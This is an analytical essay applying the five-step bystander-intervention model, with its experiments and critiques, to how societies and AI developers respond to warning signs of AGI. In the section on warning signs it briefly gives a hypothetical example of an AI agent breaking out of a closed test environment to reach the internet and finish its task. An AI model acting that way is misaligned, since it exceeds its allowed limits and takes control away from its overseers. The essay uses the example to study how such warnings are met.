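# The five-step model of bystander intervention applied to warning signs of AGI

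## What are the five steps, and what can stop a bystander at each?

The five-step model of bystander intervention, from social psychology, describes what has to happen before a witness to an emergency helps. Two American psychologists, Bibb Latané and John Darley, set it out in full in *The Unresponsive Bystander* (1970). In their model, a bystander has to notice that something is happening, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility for acting, decide how to help, and carry out that decision. A failure at any step ends in inaction. The model began with street crime and medical emergencies, but it can also be applied to artificial intelligence. If evidence appears that AI systems are becoming very powerful, or are acting against their instructions, and little happens in response, the model can help identify the step at which the response stopped.

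### Where the model came from

The model grew out of the murder of Kitty Genovese, who was stabbed to death at her home in Queens, New York, in March 1964. The *New York Times* wrongly reported that 38 neighbours had watched and that none had phoned the police during the attack. Commentators blamed apathy, alienation and moral decay. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, objected that such explanations treat people who fail to help as different from everybody else, so everybody else can avoid thinking that they might have done the same. They looked instead at the neighbours' situation. Each neighbour could see lights and figures in the other windows, and so knew that others were watching, but could not tell what they were doing.

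Darley and Latané tested this idea with a staged seizure. The people who failed to report it did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these people had never decided against helping and were still torn when the experiment ended. This is a large part of the appeal of a model with separate steps, because it allows for someone who cares and still does nothing.

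### The steps and their obstacles

A bystander first has to notice the event, and the usual obstacle is distraction. A course text from the American college CNM gives the example of big cities, where too much is going on for people to notice everyone who needs help. People also notice less when they have company, according to the same text, whereas someone alone in the house for a night hears noises that were always there. Being in a hurry may also keep people from noticing. In a 1973 experiment described in a Macmillan social psychology textbook, Darley and a colleague, Batson, had trainee ministers rehearse a talk about compassion and then sent them to another building to give it, past a person hunched and moaning in a doorway. Trainees who were told they were late were less likely to help. However, a trainee who rushed past may have noticed the person and felt unable to stop, in which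 case the failure came at a later step.

Next the bystander has to interpret the event as an emergency. Many emergencies are ambiguous, and because they are also rare, people lean towards a harmless explanation. Other bystanders make this worse. Someone who is unsure keeps a calm face while looking round to see how the others are taking it, and the others do the same. Everyone may be uneasy, but because they hide it, each person sees a calm group and concludes that there is nothing to worry about. Psychologists call this shared misreading pluralistic ignorance. Macmillan reports that bystanders who can talk to each other, and have some encouragement to do so, are not held back in this way.

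The Genovese case, the most famous example in the field, seems to belong largely here once its facts are corrected. According to Simply Psychology's *Bystander Effect In Psychology*, Manning, Levine and Collins went through the court records in 2007 and found that only a few people saw Genovese and her attacker, that the others only heard screams, and that the fatal stabbing took place in a stairwell out of most witnesses' view. Macmillan adds that a dozen people reported hearing yelling and that most of them took it for a lovers' quarrel. Darley and Latané had explained the case mainly by witnesses leaving the matter to one another, an explanation that lasted for decades. It is doubtful if the corrected account is right, because many of the neighbours never reached the question of who should help.

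A bystander who recognises an emergency still has to take responsibility for it. Even people who judge the danger correctly can be stopped here by diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less duty to act because others could act instead. Darley and Latané gave several reasons for this. When several people are present, they share the pressure to help that would fall entirely on a lone witness, and they share the blame if nobody helps. A witness who cannot see what the others are doing may also assume that one of them has already called for help, and that a second attempt would be redundant or even get in the way.

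Bystanders can hold back even without a crowd. Simply Psychology describes an experiment in which Shotland and Straw (1976) staged a fight between a man and a woman in front of male participants. Three times as many men stepped in when the woman screamed that she didn't know her attacker as when she screamed that she didn't know why she had married him, although the violence was the same. When the two seemed to be married, the men apparently saw the fight as the couple's own business.

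The next step is deciding how to help, and people may lack the skill. Macmillan mentions a study of staged collapses on the subway in which researchers had to exclude two trials because a nurse was on the train and rushed to the victim at once. Training probably supplies more than technique, since a nurse may also feel that helping a collapsed passenger is a nurse's job. Darley and Latané distinguished direct intervention from reporting the emergency to someone qualified to handle it. Direct intervention, such as putting out a fire or swimming out to someone who is drowning, often takes knowledge or strength and may be dangerous. Reporting takes very little knowledge or strength, but it does require someone qualified to report to.

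The fifth step is to carry out the help despite the risks. Darley and Latané found fears of injury, public embarrassment, police procedures and lost working days or jobs behind the familiar remark "I didn't want to get involved". *Empowering bystanders*, a paper on academic bullying, lists last-minute doubt and fear of retaliation as obstacles at this step. Simply Psychology mentions the worry that onlookers will mistake the helper for the culprit.

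A bystander may also be held back by audience inhibition, or evaluation apprehension, which is reluctance to act for fear of looking foolish to others. EBSCO's reference article *Bystander intervention and social psychology* gives the example of a person who steps out of a crowd to resuscitate an unconscious man and discovers that he is only drunk. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* reasonably pairs audience inhibition with this last step. But it also interferes earlier, because people who are afraid of looking foolish hide their alarm, which contributes to pluralistic ignorance.

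Other people can hinder a bystander at several steps. Macmillan's online exercise *Concept Practice* attributes to Darley and Latané the view that the more bystanders there are, the less likely any one of them is to notice an event, interpret it as an emergency, and therefore take responsibility. Audience inhibition can also hinder a bystander at the final step, acting.

### Wording and order

Accounts of the model differ over its last two steps. In EBSCO's summary of the 1970 book, the bystander decides exactly what to do and then has to carry it out successfully. *Efficacy of a bystander intervention for preventing dating violence in Brazilian adolescents* also separates deciding what to do from doing it. Textbooks often instead emphasize the decision to help. Macmillan's fifth step, for example, is deciding whether to help at all, after a quick calculation of the risks. Simply Psychology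 gives both versions on one page.

The difference hardly matters on a street, but it may matter a good deal for an organisation. A company might resolve to fix a danger, then do the job badly or drop it halfway. Under the textbook wording it has passed all five steps, because it decided to help, but under the wording that EBSCO attributes to Latané and Darley it has failed the fifth. The latter wording is the better one to keep, with a small addition from the textbooks. Bystanders must know of a form of help before they can choose it, and fear of the consequences for themselves is among the main reasons they don't carry out the help they have chosen.

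It is harder to tell how strictly Darley and Latané meant the order. EBSCO describes a sequence of mental events that must all occur for someone to help, so a negative outcome at any of them is enough to prevent it. *The role of physical exercise in promoting bystander intervention in school bullying* makes the stronger claim that people work through the steps one at a time ("done in succession"). Darley and Latané's own observations fit the weaker claim better. Non-helpers wavered, and when the psychologists asked participants afterwards what had crossed their minds, most ticked very few of the thoughts listed. The psychologists' impression was that participants had had few coherent thoughts at all.

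It seems safest to treat the steps as five conditions, each normally depending on the one before, and to expect that people will sometimes return to an earlier one. For example, someone who can't think of a way to help may find it more comfortable to decide that there was no emergency.

### A smell of gas

Suppose five households share a stairwell in a block of flats, and the stairs smell of gas at seven in the evening, but nobody calls the gas company.

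Suppose gas is leaking in a block of flats, and the residents of each floor stop at a different step. The first step is to notice the event. The man on the ground floor comes in with a heavy cold, talking on his phone, and smells nothing. The second is to interpret it as an emergency. The woman on the first floor smells something, but she sees him walk in unconcerned and decides that somebody has burnt their dinner. The third is to take responsibility. The couple on the second floor are sure it is a leak, but they are also sure that somebody has reported it, because the whole building must be able to smell it by now. The fourth is to know how to help. A student on the third floor, who moved in last week, would gladly deal with it but doesn't know that there is an emergency number or where the shut-off valve is. The fifth is to act. The woman on the top floor has the number but doesn't call,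 because last winter she called the engineers out over what proved to be a tin of paint thinner, and the neighbours, who stood in the cold for an hour, have mentioned it since.

From the street these are five closed doors, and the gas company's records would show the same thing for every household, which is no call. An observer with only that to go on might well conclude that the residents don't care. Yet each household has stopped at a different step, and what would get one of them moving is useless to the next:

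- The ground floor needs a detector that sounds an alarm, since a man who smells nothing cannot act on a smell.
- The first floor needs a conversation. One neighbour saying aloud "that's gas, isn't it?" would remove the false calm.
- The second floor needs somebody to make the call their job in particular. Markey (2000), in a field study that CNM describes, asked for help in about 400 online chat groups, and replies took about 37 seconds when the request named one participant and 51 when it named nobody.
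- The third floor needs a notice on the wall with the emergency number and a line or two on what not to touch.
- The top floor needs a lower price for being wrong. American states and Canadian provinces have taken this approach with "Good Samaritan" laws, which, as Macmillan explains, protect people who try in good faith to save someone from liability for harm they cause. A promise from the landlord that nobody will complain about a false alarm might be enough here.

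A remedy for one step can't replace a remedy for another. A detector in the hall doesn't help the couple on the second floor, who already know about the gas. It might even make them less likely to phone, because a siren that everyone can hear gives them more reason than a smell to think somebody else has called. Even a remedy that works may only move the failure to a later step. After the alarm alerts the man on the ground floor to the leak, he could still stop at any of the four remaining steps.

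### Two kinds of warning sign

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Some definitions require the level of an ordinary worker and others that of the best specialists, so two people can disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

Warning signs of AGI come in two kinds. A capability sign is evidence that AI systems are nearing AGI, such as a test result or a trend. For example, specialists might write a set of problems meant to stay out of reach for years, and a new system might solve most of them within months. A conduct sign is evidence that AI systems act against their instructions or beyond their authority. For example, a developer might tell an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) to stay inside a closed test environment, and the agent might find a way out to the internet to finish its task.

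Capability signs and conduct signs leave a bystander with different things to work out. A capability sign does not necessarily harm anyone, and the company that built the system may well announce it as an achievement, so people can notice it and believe it without seeing any need for help. A conduct sign is more like the smell on the stairs, because something has gone wrong, though it may be a minor fault that an engineer will soon fix.

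"Bystander" is used a little broadly here to mean any person or organization that could help, including governments, outside experts, the public, the companies that build the systems, and those companies' employees. If a sign appears and little follows, all of these bystanders look alike from outside, much as the five households did. The question is which step fails first for each bystander and each kind of sign.

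## How well has the sequence been tested, and how can a failed step be identified?

An experimenter can distinguish failures that look alike to an onlooker by changing one thing about a situation and seeing whether people behave differently. Latané and Darley published two such experiments in 1968. In one, people mostly failed to recognize an emergency, and in the other, they mostly recognized it but didn't take responsibility for responding.

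### Smoke in a waiting room

In the first experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) sat students in a waiting room with a questionnaire, then let smoke in through a wall vent. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and the rest sat in groups of three real participants. The experimenters waited six minutes to see whether anyone would report the smoke.

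The smoke was reported by 75% of the lone students and 10% of the students who sat with two passive actors. In the groups of three, somebody reported it in 3 groups out of 8, or 38%. A group of three has three chances to produce a report, so if each member had behaved like a lone student, roughly 98% of the groups should have reported the smoke (1 − 0.25³). Three people acting independently would produce a report 38% of the time if each had only about a 15% chance of making one, which is close to the rate among students who sat with actors.

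Being with others slowed noticing. Lone students usually noticed the smoke in under 5 seconds, while students in company took about 20. But a 15-second delay can't explain why people sat in a room filling with smoke for six minutes. In interviews afterwards, students who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it was not a fire, so the main failure was at interpretation.

The students probably stayed mainly because they didn't think the smoke was dangerous, as they said in the interviews. A fire would have threatened them too, so it is hard to see why a student who believed there was one would stay in the room, whoever's job it was to report it. Still, someone who has just sat through six minutes of smoke has a good reason to say that it never looked dangerous, and the interviews can't rule out diffusion of responsibility, with some students also waiting for somebody else to act.

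### A seizure over the intercom

In the staged seizure experiment, participants could not see each other's faces. Darley and Latané put each participant alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, for what they described as a discussion of student problems. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants could not talk out of turn, and all the other voices were recordings. The first speaker mentioned, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he became incoherent, begged for help, choked and went quiet. The experimenter, who was the obvious person to help, had promised not to listen in.

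Some participants believed that nobody else could hear the victim, and others believed that one or four other students could. The table gives the results for each case, with times counted from the start of the fit.

| Other listeners, as the participant believed | Participants | Reported by the end of the fit | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
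| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure. Among those who believed four other people were listening, 38% never did. Giving them more time would probably not have helped, because nobody who was still in their room three minutes after the seizure came out later.

The case for diffusion of responsibility rests on ruling out other explanations. All participants heard the same voice through the same headphones, so noticing did not vary with group size. They could not see each other's faces, so nobody could be falsely reassured by a calm expression. Everyone could also help in the same way, by walking to the assistant at the end of the corridor. Only the number of other people who could have dealt with the problem varied.

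Doubts about what was happening and how to help were fairly common among participants. On Darley and Latané's checklist of thoughts, 26 of 65 participants ticked that they didn't know exactly what was happening, 20 that it must be some sort of fake, and 18 that they didn't know what to do. But these doubts were not significantly more common in the larger groups, so they can't explain why the larger groups helped less. The experiment identifies the step at which other listeners made a difference, but it doesn't show that responsibility was the only thing holding anyone back.

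The samples were small, too. The difference in speed between participants who believed they were alone and those who believed there was one other listener was not statistically significant. Darley and Latané also told some participants that the other listener was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward. If people leave matters to whoever is best qualified, fewer of these participants should have reported the seizure, but all five did so before it ended. Darley and Latané reasoned that anyone can report an emergency, so a medical student has no special duty to. This sounds right, though five people are too few to settle it.

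For a victim, the chance that anyone helps matters more than each bystander's chance of helping. Darley and Latané calculated it with the formula 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, where *P* is one listener's chance of helping and *n* is the number of listeners. By the end of the fit, the victim's chance of getting help was 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. Larger groups were slower, however. After 45 seconds, the chance that someone had helped was about 50% with one listener and zero with five. In the smoke experiment, a group of three was only half as likely to produce a report as a single student. In these two experiments, then, misreading an emergency together reduced the chance of a response more than leaving it to others did. The comparison is rough, because the group of five listeners was hypothetical and the formula assumes that they would have acted independently.

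Participants also told Darley and Latané that they had been aware of the other listeners but that this hadn't affected what they did. Judging by the percentages in the table, it probably did, so people can sincerely report what they saw and still be wrong about why they didn't act.

### Questionnaires about all five steps

Neither experiment followed the same people through the whole sequence. The studies that come closest use questionnaires, mostly about bullying and harassment. In *Measurement of the bystander intervention model for bullying and sexual harassment*, Nickerson and colleagues (2014) wrote questions for each of the five steps and gave them to 562 secondary school students. The answers fell into five groups that matched the steps, and students' scores on each step depended on their scores on the previous step, as the model predicts.

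*The role of physical exercise in promoting bystander intervention in school bullying* (2026) reports the correlation between every pair of steps in a survey of 954 Chinese middle school pupils. A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Noticing and interpreting correlated at 0.48, interpreting and taking responsibility at 0.24, taking responsibility and knowing how to help at 0.40, and knowing how to help and acting at 0.29. Neighbouring steps are therefore linked, but not closely. The weakest link, between interpreting and taking responsibility, is so weak that a pupil's answers about one step predict very little about their answers on the other.

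If people moved through the steps strictly one at a time, steps further apart should be more weakly correlated. Responsibility should affect action only through knowing how to help, so the correlation between responsibility and action should be about 0.12, the product of each one's correlation with knowing how to help (0.40 × 0.29). It was 0.45, higher than the correlation between action and any other step. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since a poor measure of knowing how to help would make its correlations look weaker than they are. But the simplest explanation is that pupils who felt responsible were more ready to act whether or not they had worked out how.

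The same survey measured physical self-efficacy, which is roughly confidence in one's own body. Confident pupils were only slightly more likely to notice bullying or see it as serious (correlations of 0.12 and 0.13), but much more likely to feel responsible (0.46) and to say that they acted (0.52). This hints that people take on problems they expect to be able to handle, and that the order of the steps isn't fixed.

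Other studies also suggest that responsibility matters. Burn (2009) listed a barrier to stopping sexual assault for each step, and *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* (2026) applies the same framework to street harassment in Spain. In the second of its two studies, 785 adults read about a case and rated how likely they were to respond in various ways. The results suggest that feeling responsible may affect whether bystanders step in. The sample came mostly from social media and university equality offices, and 80% were women, so it is weak evidence about the average passer-by.

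A more basic problem is that all of this evidence is self-reported. Pupils who see themselves as helpful may rate themselves highly on every step, which alone would make the steps correlate. Measuring all five steps in a single survey also can't show which came first. When people are asked what they would do, they can report only an intention. The participants who sat trembling in their cubicles during the seizure would very likely have said the day before that they would help the victim.

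The systematic review *Factors associated with bystander intervention in cyberbullying* sorts the known influences on bystanders into five stages, but states that it "does not demonstrate a single causal sequence". It also adds a stage of moral and emotional arousal, which the classic model leaves implicit. The evidence so far suggests that the five steps are distinct and that people who pass one are somewhat more likely to pass the next. Nobody seems to have shown that people normally go through them in order.

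### Costs, intuitions and embarrassment

The main rival to the five-step model is the view that bystanders weigh costs and rewards. Piliavin, Dovidio, Gaertner and Clark set out a version of it in 1981. In their account, seeing someone in trouble is unpleasant, and people look for the least costly way to end the feeling. They might help, leave, or decide that the trouble isn't serious. Most of the costs and rewards are emotional, such as guilt, pride and embarrassment, and people may weigh them unconsciously.

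Walker, Kelty and Ng Tseung-Wong (2024), in *Bystander Intervention in Coercive Control*, used both approaches together. In their study, 340 Australians read about someone who dominated a partner by controlling money, tracking their phone and cutting them off from others. The couple were randomly described as the reader's friends, colleagues or strangers. Willingness to intervene, on a five-point scale built from the five steps, averaged 4.06 for friends, 3.79 for colleagues and 3.42 for strangers, while concerns about intervening were lowest for friends and highest for strangers. These differences fit a cost account well, but women reported more concerns than men and were also more willing to intervene. Costs alone can't explain that, though adding rewards that women feel more strongly could. The study doesn't distinguish between the models because it averaged the answers for all the steps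 into one score.

The two models may not conflict. Darley and Latané themselves described the seizure as a conflict between two unpleasant options, and thought that knowing others were listening made not helping less unpleasant. Weighing the options this way explains how much pressure a person is under while going through the five steps. The practical difference is that this pressure can affect early steps, such as interpretation. If reporting a fire is embarrassing, people have a motive to interpret smoke as steam.

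*An Intuitive Model of Bystander Responses to Workplace Mistreatment* raises a different objection, that bystanders may not deliberate at all. It proposes that colleagues who witness mistreatment often have no time to reason, and that whether they step in may depend on recognising it instantly. Someone who fails to help may lack a mental picture of what mistreatment looks like. This proposal is theoretical, but it fits the seizure experiment, whose participants seemed to do little reasoning. The five steps could still be conditions for helping even if people do not think through them in order.

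The most precise rival is mathematical. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, asked whether fear of embarrassment could produce the bystander effect by itself. Their example is offering a seat on a crowded bus to someone who might be pregnant. Let *r* be the chance, as the witness sees it, that any one person will disapprove, and let *N* be the number of witnesses. (The witness won't frown at himself, but the person he offers the seat to might, so *N* people can disapprove.) If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them disapproves is

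*s* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ

The witness feels pride if nobody disapproves and embarrassment if somebody does. If the pride counts as 1 and the embarrassment as *x*, the expected value of stepping in is

*v* = 1 − *s* − *sx*

Doing nothing has a value of zero, so the witness steps in whenever *v* is above zero. The number *x* measures loss aversion, which is how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. It is usually between 1.5 and 2.5 in experiments with money.

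Suppose *x* is 2 and *r* is 0.12. The witness will then step in as long as the chance of any disapproval is below one third. That chance is 12% with one witness and 32% with three, so he still acts, but with four it is 40% and he doesn't. He stops only because more people might disapprove. Nobody has become less sure that the passenger needs a seat or left the matter to anyone else. If everyone were identical, all helping would stop once there were four witnesses. Real crowds don't behave like that, so Ng and Clifton let *x* vary from person to person, and the share of people willing to act then falls gradually as the crowd grows.

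Ng and Clifton also simulated people who learn from experience. A bad reception teaches them much more than a good one, so they act until they have had too many bad receptions, then stop. After that, they keep learning by watching others embarrass themselves. In the simulations, learning makes the bystander effect stronger. The version without learning fits the existing data better, and they conclude that if people do learn this way, they learn slowly.

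Ng and Clifton collected 42 studies to check the model. They call this validation, which is too strong, because most of the studies compared only two or three group sizes and they sensibly decided not to fit their equations to them. They acknowledge that many of the results would fit a simple diffusion of responsibility just as well, with each person's chance of helping proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the group size. Their best argument against diffusion as a general explanation is that people are also less likely to take a coupon when others are present, even though nobody has a responsibility to take one.

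In the collection, a bystander effect seems to appear in harmless situations, such as dropped items and restaurant tips, and in the smoke experiments, but it is not clear in the studies of injuries and crimes. Ng and Clifton therefore limit their model to ambiguous situations without physical danger. The 1968 seizure experiment found a large effect, but one shouldn't assume that every obvious emergency produces one.

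The smoke experiment also shows that embarrassment cannot explain every failure to report. A lone student in a smoky room has no audience, not even a victim who might take offence, so in the model he should always report the smoke. However, a quarter of the students who were alone did not report it.

### Multiplying five probabilities

If help requires all five steps, the chance that a person helps is the chance that they notice, multiplied by the chance that someone who has noticed sees an emergency, multiplied by the chance that someone who sees an emergency takes responsibility, and so on. Each figure after the first is a conditional probability, so it applies only to people who have completed the earlier steps. The figures below are invented.

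| Step | Chance of passing | People left out of 1,000 | Chance of help if everyone passed this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.9 | 900 | 4.5% |
| Interpret as an emergency | 0.5 | 450 | 8.1% |
| Take responsibility | 0.3 | 135 | 13.5% |
| Know how to help | 0.6 | 81 | 6.8% |
| Act | 0.5 | about 40 | 8.1% |

The chance of help is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 4%, even though no step has less than a 30% chance of success. A campaign that gets everybody to notice raises the chance of help only to 4.5%, because 90% of people already notice. Doubling the chance of taking responsibility, from 0.3 to 0.6, doubles the chance of help to 8%.

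The step with the lowest completion rate leaves the most room for improvement, and it may not be the step where most people drop out. In the table, more people stop at interpretation (450) than at responsibility (315), but responsibility is the better step to work on because its rate is lowest. The best target also depends on how much effort each improvement takes, and writing down a telephone number may be far easier than making anyone feel responsible.

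Multiplying the five figures doesn't require the steps to be independent, but predicting the effect of a remedy does, because the prediction assumes, often wrongly, that changing one figure leaves the other four unchanged. If a siren in the block of flats gets everybody to notice the gas but lowers the chance of taking responsibility from 0.3 to 0.2, the chance of help falls to 3%.

A later step can also influence an earlier one, since people who do not know how to help are more comfortable believing that there is no emergency. Teaching them how to help may therefore also reduce denial. Suppose that clear instructions raise the chance of knowing how to help from 0.6 to 0.9. This alone raises the chance of help to about 6%. But if the instructions also make people more willing to admit that there is an emergency, and the chance of interpreting it correctly rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance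 of help is 8.5%. Someone who looked only at what people believed before they received the instructions would have identified interpretation as the failed step and recommended more evidence.

### Finding the failed step

These difficulties mean that asking people why they did nothing won't be enough. A better method is to ask them what they saw and then change one thing at a time:

1. Ask inactive people what they saw and what they took it to be. If they saw nothing, they failed to notice. If they saw it and thought it harmless, they failed to interpret it as an emergency.
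2. Give them more information about the danger. If they now act, noticing or interpretation was the obstacle. If they agree that the danger is serious and still do nothing, the obstacle comes later.
3. Name one person or body as responsible. If that person acts when a request to everyone had no effect, responsibility was probably the obstacle.
4. Give them a plan that they could carry out with the means they have. If they use it, they hadn't known how to help.
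5. Lower the cost of acting, for example by protecting people from blame for a false alarm. If they now do what they already knew how to do, the cost was stopping them.

Slaatten, Haugland and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Sexual Harassment*, pair remedies with steps in a similar way. Their programme for Norwegian secondary schools has separate lessons on detecting harassment, seeing that it needs to stop, telling a teacher, and showing disapproval. They planned to test it at 38 schools, half of which would receive the programme later and serve as a comparison. This is a good way to find out whether the programme works, but it is less useful for identifying a failed step. Every school in the programme gets all eight lessons, so a fall in harassment would not by itself show which lesson was responsible.

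The method needs care because even a single change can affect more than one step. Making someone responsible for a problem also means they will be blamed if it goes wrong, which gives them another reason to act. A plan from the authorities is also evidence that they are worried, so it may change how people interpret the situation. It helps to ask people again after each change what they believe and whose job they think it is to act, although the seizure experiment showed that their answers about responsibility are less reliable than their answers about what they saw.

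It also helps to measure more than the final result. If a named person accepts responsibility but doesn't know what to do, no one gets helped, and naming someone looks like a failure even though it worked. The sensible response is to keep naming someone and add a remedy for the next step.

Even with all the remedies in place at once, people may still fail to act when they know about the danger, agree that it is serious and that it is their responsibility, and have a plan they could realistically carry out. Apathy would then be the most likely explanation left, although Darley and Latané were right to distrust it as an explanation for the neighbours in Queens.

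## Does a model of witnesses to an emergency fit a society facing AGI?

The experiments behind the five steps put a few strangers near one emergency for a few minutes. A society facing AGI has millions of possible helpers, most of whom will never see the inside of an AI company, and it may have years to respond. Psychologists have already applied the model to climate change and refugees, which differ from the original experiments nearly as much, so there is some experience to draw on.

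### The climate precedent

The closest precedent is *The Emergency of Climate Change* (Frantz and Mayer, 2009), which used the five steps to explain why Americans were failing to act on global warming. Frantz and Mayer had distributed the analysis as a white paper to the Presidential Committee on Climate Change two years earlier, evidently hoping that officials would use it.

Frantz and Mayer found obstacles to action on climate change at every step of the model. Climate change is hard to notice, and it is ambiguous enough that people who do notice it can still doubt that it is an emergency. People then face barriers to taking responsibility. For the later steps, Frantz and Mayer pointed to whether anything a person does will make a difference, and to the balance of costs and benefits. They argued that educators and policymakers can use the model to identify the most effective ways to get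 Americans to act.

De Vries, of Delft University of Technology, suggested such remedies in a post for the LSE Business Review that applied the bystander effect to global warming. People may be more likely to act, de Vries suggested, if they understand the urgency, if the consequences affect them personally, and if they know what they can do.

Frantz and Mayer reviewed existing research and ran no tests of their own. In *Am I responsible?*, Kalch, Bilandzic and colleagues later tested whether telling people that they are responsible helps them take the third step. In three experiments, participants read newspaper articles about the climate, some of which stressed that every individual had to act. In the first experiment, about air travel, this message weakened participants' sense of moral obligation, and with it their intention to cut emissions.

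The other two experiments added readers' comments below the article. In the second, all 121 participants read that individuals were responsible. Their intentions averaged 5.7 when most commenters described living in a climate-friendly way, 4.9 when there were no comments, and 3.6 when most commenters said they didn't. In the third, with 308 participants, the comments affected intentions only when the article had stressed individual responsibility.

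Someone who hears that everybody must act, and then sees that hardly anybody does, may therefore become less willing to act. This evidence concerns intentions about trains and shopping, so it is a weak guide to how a regulator or a company would behave. The message also told everyone that they were responsible, whereas Markey's chat requests got faster replies by naming one participant.

Albayrak-Aydemir and Gleibs (2020), in *Measuring global bystander intervention and exploring its antecedents for helping refugees*, tested more of the sequence. They wrote a questionnaire about the Syrian refugee emergency, with three items for each of the first four steps, and gave it to 601 British and German participants. They left out the fifth step, acting, because help can take so many forms. The four steps fitted the answers of both groups, but the groups differed in how much they noticed the emergency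 and knew how to help, and in their donations and political support. Albayrak-Aydemir and Gleibs thought these differences were probably due to how visible the aftermath was in each country.

The steps can evidently describe how people think about a distant emergency, at least up to the point of action. This matters for AI because most people will learn of any warning sign from the news.

### From climate change to AI

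Nobody seems to have worked through all five steps for AI as Frantz and Mayer did for the climate, but some writers have covered parts of the sequence. Davies and Roy-Stang, in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), reviewed biases that could distort how developers, policymakers and the public judge advanced AI, which bears mainly on the steps of noticing and interpreting. They suggested experiments to test whether the biases work as predicted in this setting. Schubert, in *On bystander effects regarding AI risk* (2022), noted that people had cited the bystander effect as a reason society doesn't invest more in reducing risks from advanced AI, and asked how much to worry about it. A five-step account of AI therefore has to be pieced together from these partial uses, and it hasn't had even the modest testing that the model has had for bullying or refugees.

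Schubert's question is about the presence of other people, which is only part of the model. Someone can fail at any step while alone, as a quarter of the lone students did in the smoke experiment. The question is still a good one because AI has more potential bystanders than any experiment had.

De Vries suggested that people divide their responsibility by the number of bystanders, which for global warming means a world population of over 7.7 billion. Taken literally, this would leave each person with almost no responsibility, and it would be hard to explain why anyone does anything about the climate. It also overstates the effect found in the laboratory. If five listeners had divided the responsibility for reporting the seizure, each one's chance of reporting it should have fallen from 85% to 17%, but it fell to 31%, and no experiment has tested the effect with billions of bystanders.

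It also matters who the other bystanders are. Kalch and colleagues describe a survey of Australian teenagers by Fielding and Head (2012), in which those who thought the government was responsible for solving environmental problems were less inclined to act themselves, while those who thought the community was responsible were more inclined to. So believing that others should act can be associated with either more effort or less, perhaps depending on whether people see themselves as part of the group they hold responsible.

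### One helper or all of them

Diffusion of responsibility does more harm when more people have to help. In the seizure experiment one report was enough, so a victim with five listeners was about as likely to get help as a victim with one. If the victim had needed all five to report, each with a 31% chance of doing so, the chance of getting help would have been 0.31⁵, or about 0.3%.

Some responses to AI also need only one person, such as an engineer who reports that an agent has left its test environment. Restraint is harder, because if one developer declines to build a system, another may build it. Suppose five developers lead the field, and each has an 80% chance of declining to build a dangerous kind of system. If they decide independently, the chance that all five decline is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

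| How many of the five must hold back | Chance that enough of them do |
|---|---|
| At least one | 99.97% |
| At least three | 94% |
| At least four | 74% |
| All five | 33% |

To have an 80% chance that all five companies hold back, each would need to be about 96% likely to do so. An observer could think each company is fairly responsible and still expect at least one not to hold back.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the five developers decide independently, since they watch one another closely. If each is willing to hold back only when the others do, the chance that all five hold back could be much higher than 33% or close to zero, depending on what each expects of its competitors. A law that binds all five can also change the result, because it replaces five decisions with one. However, a government can bind only the developers it has power over, so restraint across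 borders may still require several governments to agree.

The answer to Schubert's question depends on which response is needed. A large number of bystanders may do little harm when someone has to report a danger, because one willing person is enough. It could do a great deal of harm when developers have to show restraint, since one who is unwilling can undo the restraint of four others.

### Bystanders who cause the danger

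Unlike the neighbours in Queens, who had not caused the attack, AI developers build the systems that may become dangerous and profit from them, so calling them bystanders can sound like an excuse. *Bystanding and Climate Change* (2012) distinguishes perpetrating, which is causing harm oneself, from bystanding, which is failing to help prevent it. It argues that citizens could achieve much more by campaigning for reform of the whole system than by reducing their own emissions, which is the focus of most ethical advice about the climate.

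A developer may build something dangerous, and it may also say nothing when a competitor does. Its duty not to cause harm shouldn't weaken because others are present, just as the owner of a leaking gas boiler shouldn't leave it to the neighbours to report the leak. A developer is also unusually well placed to help, because it can inspect its own system and switch it off.

People can also interpret a danger differently when they have caused it. In an experiment by Jang (2013), described by Kalch and colleagues, Americans read about heavy energy use and its consequences for global warming. They became less likely to believe that humans cause climate change when the article blamed Americans. This defensive reaction did not appear when the article blamed Chinese people. Telling developers that they have created an emergency may similarly lead some of them to decide that there isn't one. The five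 steps allow for this only if motives can affect the early steps as well as the last, as the view that bystanders weigh possible losses and gains suggests.

A reader of de Vries's post objected that the bystander effect was the wrong explanation, and that people fail to act on the climate because the fossil fuel industry has spent billions to convince them that there is no problem. This is a fair warning against blaming an audience for what a company has told it. Still, the model can describe how deliberate reassurance, like that from the actors in the smoke experiment, affects other people. It can't explain why anyone would stage such reassurance, which requires looking at who gains from it.

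### Distance, organisations and time

People in a waiting room can see one another's faces, whereas members of a society have to guess what millions of strangers think, and they often guess badly. UC Santa Barbara, reporting on a paper about the climate, cites an estimate that 80–90% of Americans underestimate how concerned the public is. Politicians also greatly underestimate their constituents' support for climate policy. People who think they are in a minority have less reason to act, and their inaction makes it look as if they really are in one. Pluralistic ignorance therefore doesn't require a shared room, but a society, unlike the students, can counter it by conducting an opinion poll and publishing the result.

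One person's inaction can also make it harder for another person to help. *Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction* gives the example of a government whose policies discourage companies from investing in climate-friendly products, which then encourages inaction among consumers. In the seizure experiment, the other listeners couldn't stop the participant from walking down the corridor to help. With AI, an outside expert may be unable to test a system because its developer refuses access, and the developer may be free to refuse because no government requires it to give access.

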